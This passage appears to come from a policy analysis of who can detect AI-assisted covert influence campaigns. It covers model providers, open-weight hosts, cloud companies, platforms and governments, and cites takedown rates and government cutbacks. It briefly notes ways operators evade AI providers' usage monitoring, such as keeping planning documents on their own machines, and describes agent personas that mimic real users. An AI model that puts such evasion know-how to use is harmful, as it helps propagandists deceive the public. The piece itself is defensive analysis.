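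One detection can expose much more than the task that triggered it. According to OpenAI, the investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much broader operation, including a website that OpenAI's models had not written. The "Dark Clark" reports likewise led OpenAI to the Social Research Center, whose employees had produced much of the published material themselves.

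Disciplined operators can remove this advantage and still use ChatGPT for translation or research if they keep the documents that explain the campaign on their own machines.

### Companies that host open-weight models

Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the New York Times that no company can shut down an open-weight model running on private hardware. But if an operator pays another company to run the model, that company handles the prompts and outputs. It could use the same classifiers, account links and searches for published text as OpenAI or Anthropic.

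There is little public evidence of how well monitoring works at companies that host open-weight models. Most of the published cases drawn from AI usage records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly serve their own models. A smaller host may have no threat investigators, and it would face the same problem with false positives and private conversations. It would also have a commercial reason not to monitor, because customers who object may be able to get the same model from another host. OpenAI and Anthropic have less of this problem because customers who leave have to accept a different model.

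A shared rule for all hosts would remove that advantage, but it would push the most determined operators onto their own computers. CopyCop's small model, for example, would fit on one graphics card. The rule would therefore be more effective against operators who need large models or have no technical staff.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company that rents out bare machines sees less than a host. It knows who pays, which network addresses connect, and how much computing and traffic the customer uses. It does not normally inspect what happens inside the machine, so a propaganda network writing 3,000 articles would look much like a business summarising customer emails.

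Cloud companies could be more useful after somebody else has found an operation. A fake news site's domain can lead to its server, and the server to a paying customer who may have rented others. LKM, for example, put about 70 fake news sites on shared infrastructure. Such an inquiry has fewer drawbacks than reading every customer's data, though a mistaken shutdown could take a genuine business offline.

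American law does not require hosts or cloud companies to look for covert political campaigns. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Identity checks could make it harder to rent servers under a false name, but resellers could weaken these checks as they do those of model providers. The reporting rule would not have covered CopyCop's method, because using a finished model to write articles is not training.

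### Social media platforms

Social media platforms can still study how an operation's accounts behave, whatever model the operation uses. Meta argues that detection based on such behaviour works however convincing the AI-generated text is. It also thinks human and organisational bottlenecks still keep operators from automating everything.

Agents may disguise some of this behaviour. *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, describes AI systems that adopt different personas and imitate the habits of real users. A program can easily vary its wording and posting times, but it still needs accounts, which leave traces. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they were old enough to look established.

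Independent tests suggest that platforms miss many fake accounts. Between September and November 2025, researchers from the same centre paid about €252 for more than 100,000 likes, comments and similar actions from over 30,000 fake accounts on seven platforms, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. Four weeks later, the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96 percent of the accounts the researchers identified, X 82 percent, YouTube and Bluesky 55 percent each, Facebook 39 percent and Instagram 22 percent.

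Other studies found higher removal rates. In the second quarter of 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified about 300 accounts belonging to a Russian operation called Matryoshka. According to Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media*, X removed 73 percent of the posts that the researchers detected, and TikTok and Bluesky removed over 90 percent. Democracy Reporting International found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates around five elections, and TikTok removed 78.9 percent of them after the organization reported them.

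The experiment with purchased engagement is the better test of whether platforms can find fake accounts on their own, because the researchers had paid for the accounts and so knew which were fake. The other two studies counted only what outsiders had found. In the TikTok study, the removals also followed reports to the company. NATO StratCom COE reports the same pattern in the engagement experiment, where TikTok cleaned up posts the researchers had flagged, but similar activity persisted on posts they had not flagged.

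The purchased accounts were not a political campaign, so the experiment does not measure how often platforms catch a patient political network run by agents. Companies may put their best investigators on state-backed networks and leave cheap likes to automated systems. The agents that sellers now use may also be harder to spot than older bots. In a statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal, the centre said AI-enabled bots were blending into real conversations instead of posting obvious spam.

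Takedowns can also change an operation without ending it. After years of pressure, the operators of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, split part of their work into smaller efforts aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Each may be harder to find than one large network, but also less able to reach a mass audience. Meta publishes technical indicators to help others track such changes.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. The United States has no equivalent federal duty. At least one company now reports publicly less often. Meta (2026) lists quarterly threat reports for late 2024 and early 2025 but half-yearly ones for 2026. Outsiders therefore have to wait longer for Meta's findings,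 though this does not prove that Meta looks for influence operations less often.

### Governments

Governments can see some evidence that no company can. An intelligence service may intercept messages between operators, recruit an informant or follow payments to a sponsor. Police can seize a server with a court order, and the prompts may still be on its disk, whoever made the model.

The agent campaigns of 2026 are the best evidence that this helps. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts worked to identify the operators without any AI provider's records of the prompts, though the public cannot tell how much each contributed. A government can also act more openly, as the US Justice Department did in 2023 when it charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. Its allegations match some of the tactics that the ChatGPT user later described.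 An indictment has little effect on officers who remain in China, but it puts detailed evidence on record.

Intelligence work is expensive, and a search for foreign propaganda can also flag citizens who hold the same opinions. The party in power can use such a search to treat criticism as a foreign plot. A body that relies on public evidence, such as France's VIGINUM, avoids some of these problems because others can check its findings.

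The United States has cut back much of its work against foreign influence operations. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. Officials evidently still had enough capacity to notice the agent campaigns the following year, but with fewer staff they will probably send platforms fewer warnings. Without a warning, a platform may not notice an operation that runs its model locally, and so sends nothing to an AI provider, until the operation has gained an audience.
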